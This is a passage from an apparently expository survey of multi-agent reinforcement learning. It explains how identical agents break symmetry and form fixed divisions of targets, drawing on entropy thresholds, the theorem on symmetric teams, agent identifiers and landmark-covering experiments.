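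Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, found the same threshold for a different algorithm. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a running estimate, Q, of the reward for each action. In the Boltzmann version, it chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where the temperature T controls exploration. They showed that there can be more than one resting point only if ac ≥ 16, where a and c measure how strongly each agent's better choice depends on the other's behaviour, divided by T. In the coverage game both equal −2/T, so the condition becomes 4/T² ≥ 16, or T ≤ ½. They also proved that two-action learning of this kind cannot cycle at any positive temperature, so when T is above ½ it reaches the symmetric point from every starting position.

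Most two-action games with several solutions change more abruptly. In the typical coordination game Kianercy and Galstyan describe, one solution suddenly disappears as exploration increases, leaving only the risk-dominant one. In a symmetric game, this is the better choice against a partner acting at random. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) uses this effect to select a solution. In the two-action games it describes, if one agent explores enough for a while, learning ends at the risk-dominant solution regardless of where it began. When the targets are equal, no solution is risk-dominant. Raising τ above ½ for long enough would erase the agents' preferences, but new ones would form from small chance differences once τ was lowered again.

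### Entropy in longer games

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues proved that such a threshold also exists outside two-action games, in finite cooperative tasks where each agent acts on its own observations (*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, 2025). Their proof covers policies with a separate parameter for every action in every possible history. Above some finite entropy weight, following the exact gradient leads to the same joint policy from every starting point, and relabelling the task by any of its symmetries leaves that policy unchanged. An earlier version of the paper also claimed convergence for ordinary updates with noisy gradient estimates. Forkel and colleagues withdrew that claim after finding a mistake in the proof, though they still think it is true.

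Their remedy for the lost reward is to train with a high bonus and afterwards always use each policy's most probable action. This works in a game where matching on either of two risky actions gives a reward of 2, a mismatch between them gives a penalty of 2, and a third action gives a reward of 1 whatever the partner does. With a bonus weight of 1.2 or more, both trained agents favoured the third action. The remedy fails in the coverage game because the symmetric policy gives both targets exactly equal probability, so neither is the most probable.

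The threshold can also be too high to be useful. In another of their examples, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. She can turn a light on or off, show him the animal at a loss of reward, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob earns 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one, or he can take 1 without guessing. The meaning of the light is arbitrary. With a high entropy bonus, Alice shows the animal when doing so subtracts 3 from the reward. When it subtracts 8, she ends the game instead, although showing the animal could still earn the team 2. At such high entropy, Bob guesses too unreliably to make up for the larger loss.

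Tests with neural networks broadly agree with the theory. In two-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, teams trained together with an entropy weight of 0.01 averaged 24.51, but mixed teams from different training runs averaged only 15.45. With a weight of 0.05, the averages were 24.48 and 24.45, which suggests that the separate runs had learned nearly compatible conventions. In some layouts of the cooking game Overcooked, mixed teams kept improving up to a weight of 0.50, whereas earlier work had used at most 0.1. In the memory game Yokai, the gap between mixed teams and teams trained together closed only when the entropy weight was so large that the agents could no longer learn effectively. These weights cannot be compared directly with ½, because the threshold depends on the game and the size of its rewards.

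Network design mattered too. In Hanabi, networks without memory needed a much larger bonus than networks with memory before their conventions became compatible.

In long episodes, it also matters how the algorithm adds the entropy. Forkel and colleagues' method raises the entropy of each decision separately. A common alternative treats entropy as extra reward, so agents also learn to reach situations where they can act more randomly later. The two methods are identical in a single-round game. In Forkel and colleagues' counterexample, agents that match on a risky action get a second round, where each has ten meaningless options. When entropy counts as reward, raising the bonus then increases the incentive to match and so to break the symmetry.

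### The theorem on symmetric teams

Agents that share a policy can only change together, so it matters what kind of solution they reach. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) show in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that when all players receive the same payoff, a locally optimal shared policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no single player can gain by changing its own strategy. The best joint strategy is always a Nash equilibrium, because any change that benefited one player would also improve the team's result. But an equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes.

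In a symmetric strategy, players who are interchangeable in the game all choose their actions with the same probabilities. Such a strategy is locally optimal if the interchangeable players cannot raise the payoff by all making a small change together. Emmons and colleagues prove that any locally optimal symmetric strategy is a global Nash equilibrium, meaning that no single player can gain from changing strategy alone, however large the change.

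The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one player could gain by switching to some action. Now suppose all n players interchangeable with that player shift a tiny probability ε onto the action. The chance that this changes exactly one player's choice is of order nε, while the chance that it changes two or more is of order ε². For small enough ε, nearly all the effect comes from single changes, which by assumption improve the payoff on average. The shared shift would therefore raise the payoff, so the original strategy could not have been locally optimal.

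The coverage game shows how strong this guarantee is. Emmons and colleagues use a version in which two taxis choose between two groups of passengers, one going home and the other to work. The taxis earn 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they choose the same group, which is the coverage game with 1 added to every payoff. The best symmetric strategy is for each taxi to toss a fair coin. If only one taxi changes its odds, the expected payoff stays the same, because the other is still equally likely to choose either group.

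If both agents change at once in the coverage game with payoffs of 0 and 1, so that agent 1 picks A with probability ½ + ε and agent 2 with probability ½ − ε, the expected reward rises to ½ + 2ε². Neither agent could achieve this alone. A change by one agent can still destabilise the team, because it gives the other a reason to respond. If agent 1 picks A 51% of the time, agent 2 can earn 0.51 by always choosing B but only 0.49 by always choosing A. Any shift by agent 2 towards B makes A better for agent 1, so the preferences reinforce each other.

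Emmons and colleagues generalise this in a second theorem. Outside certain degenerate games, where some of the players' choices make no difference, a locally optimal symmetric strategy is also a local optimum among all strategies if and only if it is deterministic. If it involves randomising, some small joint change that treats the players differently will improve it. In practice, once a shared policy has reached a symmetric local optimum, letting just one agent continue learning cannot improve the team, because at least two have to change.

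A team can be stable at a symmetric solution even when a better asymmetric one exists. In one of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if all choose action a, and slightly more if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. All choosing a is a deterministic solution that no small change improves, so gradient learning that starts near it should stay there.

Emmons and colleagues estimated how often symmetric optima are unstable by searching for the best symmetric strategies in randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. When the payoffs were completely random, 36% to 60% of the best strategies found were unstable, depending on the size of the game. None were unstable in games where the highest payoffs came from everyone choosing the same action. Random payoffs are a poor guide to how common instability is in practical tasks, but games in which players must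 divide up roles are clearly at risk.

### How much carries over to larger tasks

The derivation leaves out most of what makes the landmark task difficult. The agents in the derivation observe nothing, so they can succeed every time only by using a fixed division. Agents in the landmark task see new positions in each episode and could divide the landmarks by distance. They also act for 25 steps, and their neural networks use the same weights in many situations, so an update based on one arrangement of landmarks can change behaviour in another. The saddle explains how a small difference can decide between equally good divisions, but not why a team would learn a fixed division.

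Agents that observe only positions and time can still develop a fixed preference. Fu and colleagues used a grid game called Bridge, in which two agents start at opposite ends of a bridge and must swap places. Only one can cross at a time, so the other has to step aside and wait. With separate policies, the agents achieved the best possible reward of −0.48 in all three training runs, and in the run that Fu and colleagues illustrate, agent 1 always crossed first. The agents' policies were almost completely predictable when they had to choose. A shared policy without an agent identifier averaged −0.64.

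The learning method can matter more than these details. Fu and colleagues also tested value decomposition, which estimates the team's value by combining separate values for each agent's actions. They proved that the standard form of this method cannot represent the payoffs of the two-agent coverage game, and two versions averaged −1.18 and −1.48 on Bridge. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) gives a more encouraging result by studying conditions under which value-based learning escapes saddle points. In that analysis, solutions are unstable when the agents' individually best actions do not form the best joint action, and continued exploration moves learning away from them.

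The 2018 landmark agents were trained with another method, MADDPG, which learns from an estimated value function. Its policies output a single acceleration rather than probabilities for a short list of actions. The proof by Emmons and colleagues requires that players can shift a tiny amount of probability onto any single action, and they warn that it does not transfer directly to some continuous distributions. The growth rate of 1/8 and the entropy threshold of ½ are therefore not predictions for the landmark team.

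Economists and computer scientists use the term equilibrium selection for the broader question of which of several stable solutions learning will reach. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that researchers have studied this extensively for one-shot games but much less for games that unfold over time. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, describe it in terms of basins of attraction, where a solution's basin is the set of starting policies from which learning reaches it. Existing theory shows that policy gradients converge once they are close enough to a stable equilibrium, but it does not predict which basin a randomly initialised team will start in.

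In the coverage game, the boundary between the two basins is the line p₁ = p₂, and each basin covers half the square of possible starting policies. In other games, the solution that is better for both players can have the smaller basin, so learning more often leads to the worse one. Shcherbinin and colleagues tested Stag Hunt, in which two players earn most by hunting a stag together but each can hunt a hare more safely alone. Ordinary policy gradients reached the better solution from only 27.0% of 441 evenly spaced starting points.

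They then used an update that also accounts for how an agent's behaviour will affect its partner's future learning, which raised the share to 42.6%. In the comparison of individual starting points, 72 switched to the better solution and none switched away. Those that switched were concentrated near the boundary between the basins, where a modest push early in training matters most, just as a small initial difference does in the coverage game. With equal targets, though, no solution is better, so such a method would need another criterion for choosing one.

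The effect was much less clear with neural networks. Shcherbinin and colleagues ran each method 25 times on several tasks. In a version of Overcooked that requires cooperation, the update based on partners' learning had the highest average score, 4.77, compared with 3.10 for the ordinary method. But the median was zero for every method, and the higher average came from a single run that scored 117. In three tasks from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, the suite that includes cooperative navigation, the methods mostly performed alike. The researchers conclude that basins are hard to observe in neural networks and that it is unclear whether their method works at a practical scale.

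The most direct way to test the saddle account for favourite landmarks would be to save the networks regularly during training and measure each agent's preferences in every saved copy. If the account is right, small early preferences should predict the final favourites, and repeating the run with different random events should often change which landmarks become favourites. Matiisen and colleagues measured preferences only in fully trained teams, so their tables are consistent with the account but cannot confirm it.

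## What tells the agents apart

The coverage game shows that learning can enlarge a difference between two agents, but the exact gradient cannot create one. *The Symmetry Trap*, by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, proves a similar result for symmetric anti-coordination games, in which players do better by choosing different actions. Agents that start with identical parameters and follow the gradient remain identical, and they end up at a saddle point where both choose at random. The paper's practical concern is that people increasingly deploy several copies of the same language model or learned policy, which start out identical.

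The initial difference can be tiny. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) describes a simulation in which two mirror-image groups of players start about 0.00001 apart and diverge exponentially. This is not a team task, and the players follow replicator dynamics, a rule from evolutionary game theory under which better-than-average strategies spread. But differences grow in a similar way in the coverage game. At a learning rate of 1, a difference of 0.01 takes 39 updates to reach 1, while a difference a thousand times smaller takes only about 98.

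An agent with a favourite keeps preferring the same target over thousands of episodes, so something permanent has to distinguish it from its partners. Separate network weights or an agent identifier can do this. Starting positions and random actions change from one episode to the next. They can send two agents to different targets in one episode, but they produce a favourite only if learning stores their effects separately for each agent.

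### The limit for indistinguishable agents

Suppose n agents each choose one of n targets at the same moment, with nothing to tell them apart. They all use the same probabilities, q₁ to q_n, and draw their choices independently. There are n! ways to assign the agents to different targets, and each has the probability q₁ × q₂ × … × q_n. The chance of covering every target is therefore

P = n! · q₁q₂…q_n ≤ n!/nⁿ

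The inequality holds because the product of n numbers that add up to 1 is largest when they are all equal. With two agents this gives the limit of ½ that Fu and colleagues proved for the coverage game, and with three it gives 6/27, or 2/9.

| Agents and targets | Highest chance of covering all targets | Highest average share of targets covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 22% | 70% |
| 4 | 9.4% | 68% |
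| 5 | 3.8% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 65% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which never falls below 63%. Without information to tell them apart, agents therefore do very badly if the team gets a reward only for full coverage, but much better if it gets some reward for each target covered. The landmark task is closer to the second case because its reward depends on the distance to every landmark.

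Showing all the agents the same random signal, such as a public coin toss, does not raise the limit. For each result, the agents still share one set of probabilities, so the same inequality applies. To exceed the limit, they need to receive different information or respond differently to the same information.

The 2018 teams covered all three landmarks in 55.2% of episodes, far above 22%. Their agents started in different places and had separate networks, and the success rate alone cannot show which of these advantages they used.

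### Separate weights and separate experience

Researchers usually give separate networks different random initial weights. *ELIGN* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) and *DCIR* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) both do this in the landmark-covering experiments described below. Even before training, two such agents respond slightly differently to the same observation. Nobody designs these differences, and they change with the random seed.

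Separate experience can make agents differ even if their initial weights are identical, because chance successes early in training push separate networks in different directions.

Agents that share a network and have no identifier can't learn to choose different targets this way. Suppose two agents share one parameter that sets their probability of choosing target A over target B, and that probability is one half. When they succeed by choosing different targets, the update from the agent at A raises the parameter and the update from the agent at B lowers it by the same amount. The updates cancel, so the network keeps no record of which agent went where. More random exploration would produce more such successes, but their effects would still cancel on average.

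### What an identifier changes

An agent identifier gives a shared network a place to store such a record. Because only one entry of a one-hot identifier is not zero, its only effect on the first layer is to add one set of learned weights that no other agent uses. If o_i is what agent i observes, the first hidden layer becomes

h_i = max(0, W·o_i + b + w_i)

where the grid W and the constants b are common to all agents, and w_i belongs to agent i. If these private weights start at random values, the agents differ slightly before training. They can also begin at zero and drift apart as the agents have different experiences.

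When agents share a network, the part private to each agent can be small. An actor of the size used in the 2018 landmark experiment has 19,077 parameters. Three separate actors would have that many each, whereas a shared actor with an identifier would give each agent 128 of its own. Those 128 are in the first layer, which everything later in the network depends on, so they can still change the agent's behaviour completely. However, the remaining parameters have to work for every agent, which may partly explain why identifiers helped less than separate networks in Tessera and colleagues' small coverage games.

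Fu and colleagues report that on Bridge, the grid game in which two agents must swap places, an identifier alone was enough for the shared policy to reach the best possible score in all three training runs, matching separate policies.

They also compared the three arrangements on ten maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. The shared policy had a higher median win rate with an identifier than without one on nine of the ten, although several gaps were only a few percentage points. The largest gap was on a map with five units against six, where the identifier raised the win rate from 35.3% to 89.1%, compared with 44.4% for separate policies. On the map MMM2, both shared policies won about 91–92% of the time, while separate policies won 13.0%.

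Fu and colleagues think separate policies did badly with larger teams because of the size of the models, and they note elsewhere that each network also has less data to learn from. In simulated football, where the teams were small, separate policies matched or beat the identifier in five of six scenarios. Fu and colleagues recommend always including agent-specific information, and trying separate policies if there are few agents.

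The StarCraft results are weaker evidence about symmetry than those from the coverage game, because units in different positions already receive different observations. An identifier may help simply by making a good division of labour easier to learn, even where a shared policy could represent one without it.

### Removing identifiers on a grid

In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) examined how identifiers affect learning itself. The agents moved around square grids with sides of 8, 16, 24 or 32 cells, and occupied between about 3% and 50% of the cells. Each agent lost 0.005 per step and gained 1 on reaching the single goal, where it then stayed. An episode ended when the agents' accumulated reward reached 0.8 times the number of agents, or when the number of steps reached eight times the grid's side length.

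The study calls its method independent Q-learning, but all the agents shared one network and one memory of past experience. An identifier was the only permanent difference between agents in the design. Training lasted up to 1,500 episodes, with 50 random seeds for each of 19 combinations of grid size and crowding.

Yamaguchi measured success as the share of test episodes in which every agent reached the goal, and also tracked how much the network's prediction errors varied during training. With identifiers, teams were successful and stable on small, sparsely occupied grids. Success became intermittent as the grids grew larger or more crowded, and eventually fell almost to zero.

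Without identifiers, these three regimes disappeared. The success rate and the stability measure hardly changed with crowding, and no coordinated regime appeared even under the easier conditions. The variation in prediction errors stayed low, but the gradients were often several times larger than with identifiers. Yamaguchi concludes that small, persistent differences between agents drive both the coordination and the instability, and that identical agents amplify noise by all changing in the same direction.

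The proposed mechanism is "kernel drift", in which an agent's surroundings respond differently as its partners' policies change. According to the paper, removing the identifiers stops this drift because every agent then faces the same effective environment. That doesn't follow, because an environment can be the same for all agents at any moment and still change whenever the shared policy is updated. Errors did vary less in the experiment, but that doesn't establish this explanation.

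Input length may also confound the comparison. A one-hot identifier needs one input per agent, so its length ranged from 2 to 288 across the 19 combinations, and some of the effect of crowding may come from the longer inputs. Keeping the input length fixed and shuffling the identifiers between episodes would help separate the effects of crowding and input length. Every agent had to reach the same goal, so the experiment doesn't show that identifiers create favourite targets, although it does show that they can change how a shared network learns.

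### The order of the inputs

The order in which an observation lists the other agents can also help identify them. In the default landmark set-up, each partner always appears in the same position, so agent 3 can learn to respond differently to agents 1 and 2 even though they look and move alike. For example, if agent 1 usually takes landmark 1, agent 3 can learn to leave that landmark to the partner listed first.

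A fixed order of agents in the observation sometimes works as a hidden identifier. Suppose every agent receives the same list of all the agents' positions, along with its own position. An agent can then work out its index by finding its own position in the list, as long as no two agents are in the same place. A shared network could use this index to assign permanent roles without an explicit identifier.

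Some kinds of list do not reveal an agent's own number. In the 2018 task, an agent observes its own position followed by those of its two partners, and any of the three agents could receive the same observation if their positions were exchanged accordingly. The order still lets each separate network identify its partners consistently. Matiisen and colleagues found that shuffling the agents' order in each episode weakened their preferences, which suggests that stable numbering matters in practice.

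### Starting from the same point

Agents in a landmark task differ most obviously in their starting positions. Ma and colleagues removed this difference in a 2022 test by putting all the agents at the centre of the world and the landmarks at random points on a surrounding circle. Every agent was then equally far from every landmark, so distance gave no reason to prefer one assignment to another. The agents had trained with ordinary starting positions and encountered this arrangement only in testing.

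The researchers tested whether an extra reward for predictable behaviour would help. Each agent learned a model that predicted its next observation from its current observation and action. It earned more when its actual next observation was close to what its own model, or its neighbours' models, would have predicted. In principle, predictable agents make it easier for their partners to tell which landmarks will be free.

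Lin and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 with five agents and another extra reward. They fed the same observation to two agents and compared the resulting action probabilities. A separate network then learned when to reward the agents for acting alike and when to reward them for acting differently. These are the average episode rewards from both studies:

| Team | Ordinary start | Equidistant start | Change |
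|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, limited view, team reward only | 139.1 | 97.5 | −30% |
| 3 agents, limited view, ELIGN | 155.9 | 110.3 | −29% |
| 3 agents, full view, team reward only | 154.0 | 150.4 | −2% |
| 3 agents, full view, ELIGN | 161.7 | 152.1 | −6% |
| 5 agents, limited view, team reward only | 459.9 | 328.2 | −29% |
| 5 agents, limited view, ELIGN | 498.2 | 357.4 | −28% |
| 5 agents, limited view, DCIR | 525.9 | 360.5 | −31% |

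Teams with either extra reward scored higher from the equidistant start. But they also scored higher from ordinary starts, and with a limited view every team in the table lost close to 30%. The results therefore don't show that either reward made teams less dependent on different starting positions. With five agents, DCIR's lead over ELIGN in the equidistant test was 3.1 points, well within the standard errors of 9.7 and 19.5.

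The loss may have little to do with symmetry. With a limited view, an agent could see only 0.5 units in a world 2 units wide. The landmarks were near the outer edge, so the agents at the centre could not see any at first. In the team-reward-only condition, the average number of occupied landmarks per step fell from 0.46 to 0.26 with a limited view, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 when Ma and colleagues gave the agents a full view.

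The same pattern appeared in a four-agent task with two slow, large agents and two fast, small ones. Occupancy fell from 0.57 to 0.27 with a limited view, but only to 0.54 with a full view. These agents were never fully interchangeable, so the missing information is a more likely explanation for most of the loss.

We would expect the small loss with a full view if each agent's network already contained a preference, because agents with fixed targets do not need different starting positions to separate. But the standard errors for occupancy with a full view were 0.11 and 0.12, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. Neither study reports which landmark each agent reached. A preference table from the equidistant start would be a good test for favourites, because distance could not explain an agent's choices.

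Lin and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which the agents could see every target. Five agents started together on one target, with the other four targets around them. Four agents needed to leave, and the share that did was 69% with an existing method such as ELIGN and 97% with DCIR. This tests more directly whether agents can leave a shared position, but it counts only departures, so four agents that all went to the same new target would still score 100%.

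### Moving particles and noisy rewards

Physicists have studied the same problem in agents modelled as active particles, which propel themselves continuously through space. *From Geometry to Strategy*, by Hongkun Li, Jianli Liu and colleagues, appeared in *Physical Review E* in July 2026. According to Loughborough University's summary, *New Publication on cooperative and competitive behaviors in multiagent reinforcement learning systems*, the agents learned to capture targets that kept reappearing in circular, elliptical and square arenas.

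Cooperating agents often divided the arena between them, while competing agents tended to use overlapping areas. Shared reward can explain part of this difference. When a capture by one agent rewards both, its partner has no reason to chase the same target. When each agent is rewarded only for its own captures, both have a reason to stay near the richest area, even if this makes them less efficient as a pair. Whether cooperating agents divided the space also depended on the shape of the arena, the number of agents and where the targets were concentrated.

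The researchers also tested "blind" agents that could not perceive the targets. These agents still divided the arena, but only rarely. The study suggests that memory and interactions between agents may be enough to create an asymmetry.

Adding noise to the rewards made such divisions easier to reach. According to the study, noise let agents leave metastable symmetric states, where performance was moderate, and reach fully asymmetric ones, where it was best. Small differences die out in a metastable state, so the agents escape only if random changes push them far enough away. At the saddle in the coverage game, by contrast, even a tiny difference grows, so noise only needs to supply a starting point.

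Noise in the reward can separate the agents even if both receive the same team reward, provided that they have separate parameters. In the simplest learning rule for the coverage game, an agent's update depends on the reward multiplied by a term for the action it took. A random increase in the reward therefore pushes the agents' preferences in opposite directions if they took different targets, and in the same direction if they took the same target.

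*Hidden organization of trajectories* (Li, Gepshtein and colleagues), a separate study with some of the same researchers, offers several ways to measure the resulting division. It compares physical particles, learning agents and people. The learning agents worked in pairs, and each agent had its own policy network. Each pair had to collect ten targets and get at least one agent to an exit. Collecting all the targets earned a total reward of 1, while failing to exit carried a penalty of 9, so exiting in time mattered much more than collecting every target.

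Coverage is the share of the region that at least one agent visited, counted in square cells a tenth of the system's length across. Overlap is the share of points on one agent's path that lie within one cell width of the other agent's path, averaged over both agents. It ignores time, so two agents that follow the same route ten seconds apart overlap completely. Spreading is the average distance between the agents at the same moment.

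Capture asymmetry compares how many targets each agent collects:

A = |N_a − N_b| / (N_a + N_b + ε)

N_a and N_b are the two agents' totals, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one agent captures seven targets and the other three, A is about 0.4. A is close to 1 if one agent captures every target and 0 if they capture equal numbers.

These measures detect different kinds of division. If each agent collects five targets in its own half of the region, there is little overlap but no capture asymmetry. If one agent collects targets while the other goes straight to the exit, capture asymmetry is high. Li and colleagues call the first pattern territorial division and the second task division. When the targets lay in two bands, an automatic grouping method favoured three groups of behaviour, which would have merged the two patterns. Li and colleagues used four groups to keep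 the patterns separate, partly because their capture asymmetries were so different.

None of the four measures directly tests for favourites. Two agents could take opposite halves in every episode but swap sides at random, giving low overlap each time without either agent preferring a side. The maps in the same study are more useful because they combine the paths from all test episodes and colour each cell by how often each agent visited it. Agents that swapped sides would produce a mixture of colours instead of the two clearly separate colours expected from fixed territories.

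Li and colleagues kept only the training runs in which the reward settled at a steady level. This makes sense for classifying finished strategies, but it leaves out teams that kept changing their behaviour or never learned to coordinate, so the retained runs cannot be used to estimate how often training leads to a stable division.

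## Why agents settle on a fixed division instead of adapting

Because starting positions change from episode to episode, a fixed division of the targets will sometimes make an agent pass a nearby target to reach its distant favourite.

### The cost of ignoring distance

Suppose two agents and two targets start at independent, uniformly random points on a line of length 1. Under a fixed assignment, agent 1 always goes to target 1 and agent 2 to target 2. Two random points on the line are 1/3 apart on average, so the agents travel an expected total distance of 2/3.

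The best matching depends only on the order of the four points. They cut the line into five pieces with an average length of 1/5 each, and the agents never need to leave the three inner pieces. The possible orders fall into three groups, each with probability 1/3. These are the average total distances for the two possible matchings:

| Order along the line | Shorter matching | Other matching |
|---|---|---|
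| Both agents on the same side of both targets | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Agents and targets alternate | 2/5 | 4/5 |
| Both targets between the agents, or both agents between the targets | 2/5 | 4/5 |

A team that always uses the best matching therefore travels (4/5 + 2/5 + 2/5)/3 = 8/15 on average. Agents with fixed targets travel 25% further, since 2/3 divided by 8/15 is 1.25. All of the extra distance comes from the one third of episodes in which the fixed assignment is the longer matching, where it doubles the average distance. In another third, both agents start on the same side of both targets and the two matchings are equally long. In the final third, the fixed assignment is the shorter matching.

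A fixed assignment also covers both targets every time, unlike simple adaptive rules. If each agent goes to its nearest target, both choose the same one whenever they start on the same side of the midpoint between the targets. For a midpoint at m, this happens with probability m² + (1 − m)², which averages 7/12, so the rule leaves a target uncovered in 58% of episodes.

### What adapting requires

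To find the best matching, each agent has to compare two sums of distances, one for each way of pairing the agents with the targets. It needs to know where its partner is, and it needs its partner to reach the same answer. If the agents can't work out the matching in advance, each has to infer where the other is heading from how it moves.

Ties make adapting harder. In the first row of the table, both agents start on the same side of both targets and set off in the same direction whichever targets they have chosen, so their early movements don't reveal their choices. If each agent resolved these ties with its own coin toss, they would choose the same target in half of them, or one sixth of all episodes. Suppose an uncovered target reduces the team's reward as much as travelling the full length of the line. The best matching saves 2/15 of that length on average compared with a fixed division,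 so it is better only if it leaves a target uncovered in less than 13% of episodes. With independent coin tosses, this happens in 17%.

The rule "the leftmost agent takes the leftmost target" avoids the problem because it always gives a shortest matching and both agents can apply it. It gives neither agent a favourite target, but it is still a convention, since sending the leftmost agent to the rightmost target would be just as good in a tie.

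Agents with fixed favourites need even less information. *ConventionPlay* (2026) gives the example of driving on the right, which lets drivers avoid collisions without knowing where the others are going. In the same way, an agent whose partner always takes target 2 can go to target 1 without looking at its partner.

### Why one agent cannot start adapting alone

Once a team has a fixed division, an agent that begins to adapt on its own makes things worse. Consider the episodes in which swapping targets would shorten the journey. If both agents swap, the team saves an average distance of s = 2/5. If only one does, they end up at the same target at a cost of c. When the partner swaps with probability p, swapping is the better choice only if

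ps − (1 − p)c > −pc, or p > c/(s + 2c)

With c again equal to the length of the line, p has to be above 42%. For a partner that has learned always to keep its own target, p is far below this, and a little random exploration will not raise it enough. The fixed division is therefore a local optimum, even though the team would do better if both agents swapped.

Agents that had not yet formed a habit, and swapped half the time in these episodes, would already be above the threshold and could learn to adapt. The outcome depends on whether a fixed preference forms before the networks learn to distinguish the arrangements in which swapping helps. The preference seems likely to form first, because following one slot in the input is a much simpler rule than comparing sums of distances, but this has not been measured directly. Teams can also end up between a fixed division and full adaptation. In the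 2018 preference table, two of the three agents exchanged landmarks in a quarter of the counted episodes.

### Two agents and six landmarks

In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023, first circulated in 2022), Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues measured fixed divisions and success in the same experiment. Two "autotelic" agents, which set their own goals, moved around a room with six landmarks on its walls, starting from random positions. Each could sense its distance and angle to every landmark and to its partner.

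Six of the 21 goals required one particular landmark to be reached, and the other 15 required two, one by each agent. Each agent was rewarded for achieving its own goal, and two-landmark goals earned twice the reward of one-landmark goals. The agents had separate policies without memory, trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the single-agent method that MAPPO is based on.

In ordinary training, each agent drew its goal at random and did not know its partner's. If both drew two-landmark goals, they had the same goal in only one case out of 15, and in six out of 15 their goals had no landmark in common, so they could not both succeed. Nisioti and colleagues compared this with giving both agents the same goal in half of the training episodes, or in all of them. In testing, the agents always had the same goal. The results cover 20 random seeds:

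| Goals in training | Share of episodes at preferred landmark | Evaluation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn independently | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Aligned in half of episodes | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Always aligned | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The middle column covers only goals with two landmarks. If an agent with the goal "landmarks 1 and 3" went to landmark 1 seven times and landmark 3 three times, it scored 0.7. The score cannot fall below 0.5, and with ten episodes per goal, an agent choosing at random would average about 0.62. The 0.72 for independent goals may therefore reflect a fairly weak preference, while 0.92 is clearly a strong one.

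These preferences are narrower than the favourites of 2018, because an agent could prefer landmark 3 in one pair and avoid it in another. Each of the 15 pairs can be divided in two ways, so a team could settle on any of 2¹⁵ = 32,768 sets of agreements.

Nisioti and colleagues conclude that aligned goals let agents specialise, which they call an efficient strategy for cooperation. But greater specialisation did not always come with much more reward. Going from independent to half-aligned goals raised the reward by 0.086 and the preference score by 0.087. Going from half to full alignment raised the preference score by another 0.113 but the reward by only 0.003. Most of the gain in reward may have come from practising compatible goals, with the stronger preferences as a by-product.

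The two columns may also come from different training runs. The reward for two-landmark goals was twice as large in the main experiment, but the caption to the chart of preference scores lists it as four times as large.

### Agreeing on a goal by message

Nisioti and colleagues also wanted agents to align their goals without outside help, so they added a short message game before each episode. A randomly chosen agent, the leader, draws a goal and sends one of 30 messages. The other agent, the follower, uses the message to choose its own goal.

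The messages have no meaning at first. Each agent keeps a table with a row for every goal and a column for every message, and each entry estimates the agent's expected reward when that goal and message occur together. The leader looks along the row for its goal and usually sends the message with the highest entry. The follower looks down the column for that message and usually chooses the goal with the highest entry. After each batch of episodes, both agents update the entries they used, moving each one 10% of the way towards the average reward they received. Neither agent sees its partner's goal or reward.

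In the game, agents reached an evaluation reward of 0.914, almost the same as the 0.917 for agents that were always given the same goal. Learning was slower at first because the agents had to learn the messages and the movements together. They earned a reward only if their goals didn't conflict and they could reach the landmarks.

With only 21 messages, one for each goal, an early mistake could permanently take up a message needed for another goal. A few spare messages solved this.

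When two-landmark goals gave four times as much reward as single-landmark ones, some followers learned to take a risk. If the leader's message indicated a single landmark, the follower chose a goal that combined that landmark with a second one and relied on the leader to cover the first. The follower then received the larger reward.

The messages only determined which landmarks the team should reach. The agents still had to work out which of them would go to each landmark, and they had no message for communicating this.

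### Whether limited information explains the fixed split

The agents had no memory and could not observe their partner's direction of movement. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that they specialised because this made it hard to tell where the partner was going, so keeping to a division learned in training was easier than adapting during an episode.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the agents could sense all the relevant positions. An agent could in principle use the distances and angles it sensed to calculate how far its partner was from each landmark, so both agents could apply the same matching rule from the first step. The 2018 agents also observed the positions of every landmark and partner. Knowing the partner's direction would help an agent adapt to an unpredictable partner, but two agents following a common rule would not need it.

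The first of three appendix variants relevant to the explanation gave the agents networks with memory, which could have helped them infer the partner's direction. With independent goals, this method performed worst in testing. With aligned goals, it reached the maximum reward, but the text gives no preference score for it, so the experiment does not show whether memory makes agents less likely to specialise. Nisioti and colleagues add that the networks with memory may have needed more tuning.

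In another variant, each agent could see both agents' goals. The agents learned to expect little reward when the goals were incompatible, but they performed no better than before and still seemed to specialise. In one run, agent 1 expected a high reward whenever agent 0 had the goal "landmarks 1 and 3" and its own goal included landmark 1. It had apparently learned to use agent 0's goal to predict that agent 0 would go to landmark 1 as usual, leaving agent 1 free to cover the other landmark in its own goal.

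The most informative variant used a centralised critic that also received both agents' goals. The policies received no extra information, yet the agents specialised less, and videos showed them adapting to each other within episodes. Evidently, limited information does not make fixed divisions unavoidable, and the training method matters too. However, a centralised critic does not guarantee flexibility, since the 2018 agents also had one.

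A better test would keep the goals aligned, give the policies the partner's velocity or a memory, and compare the preference scores with 0.92.

### Networks that can adapt but do not

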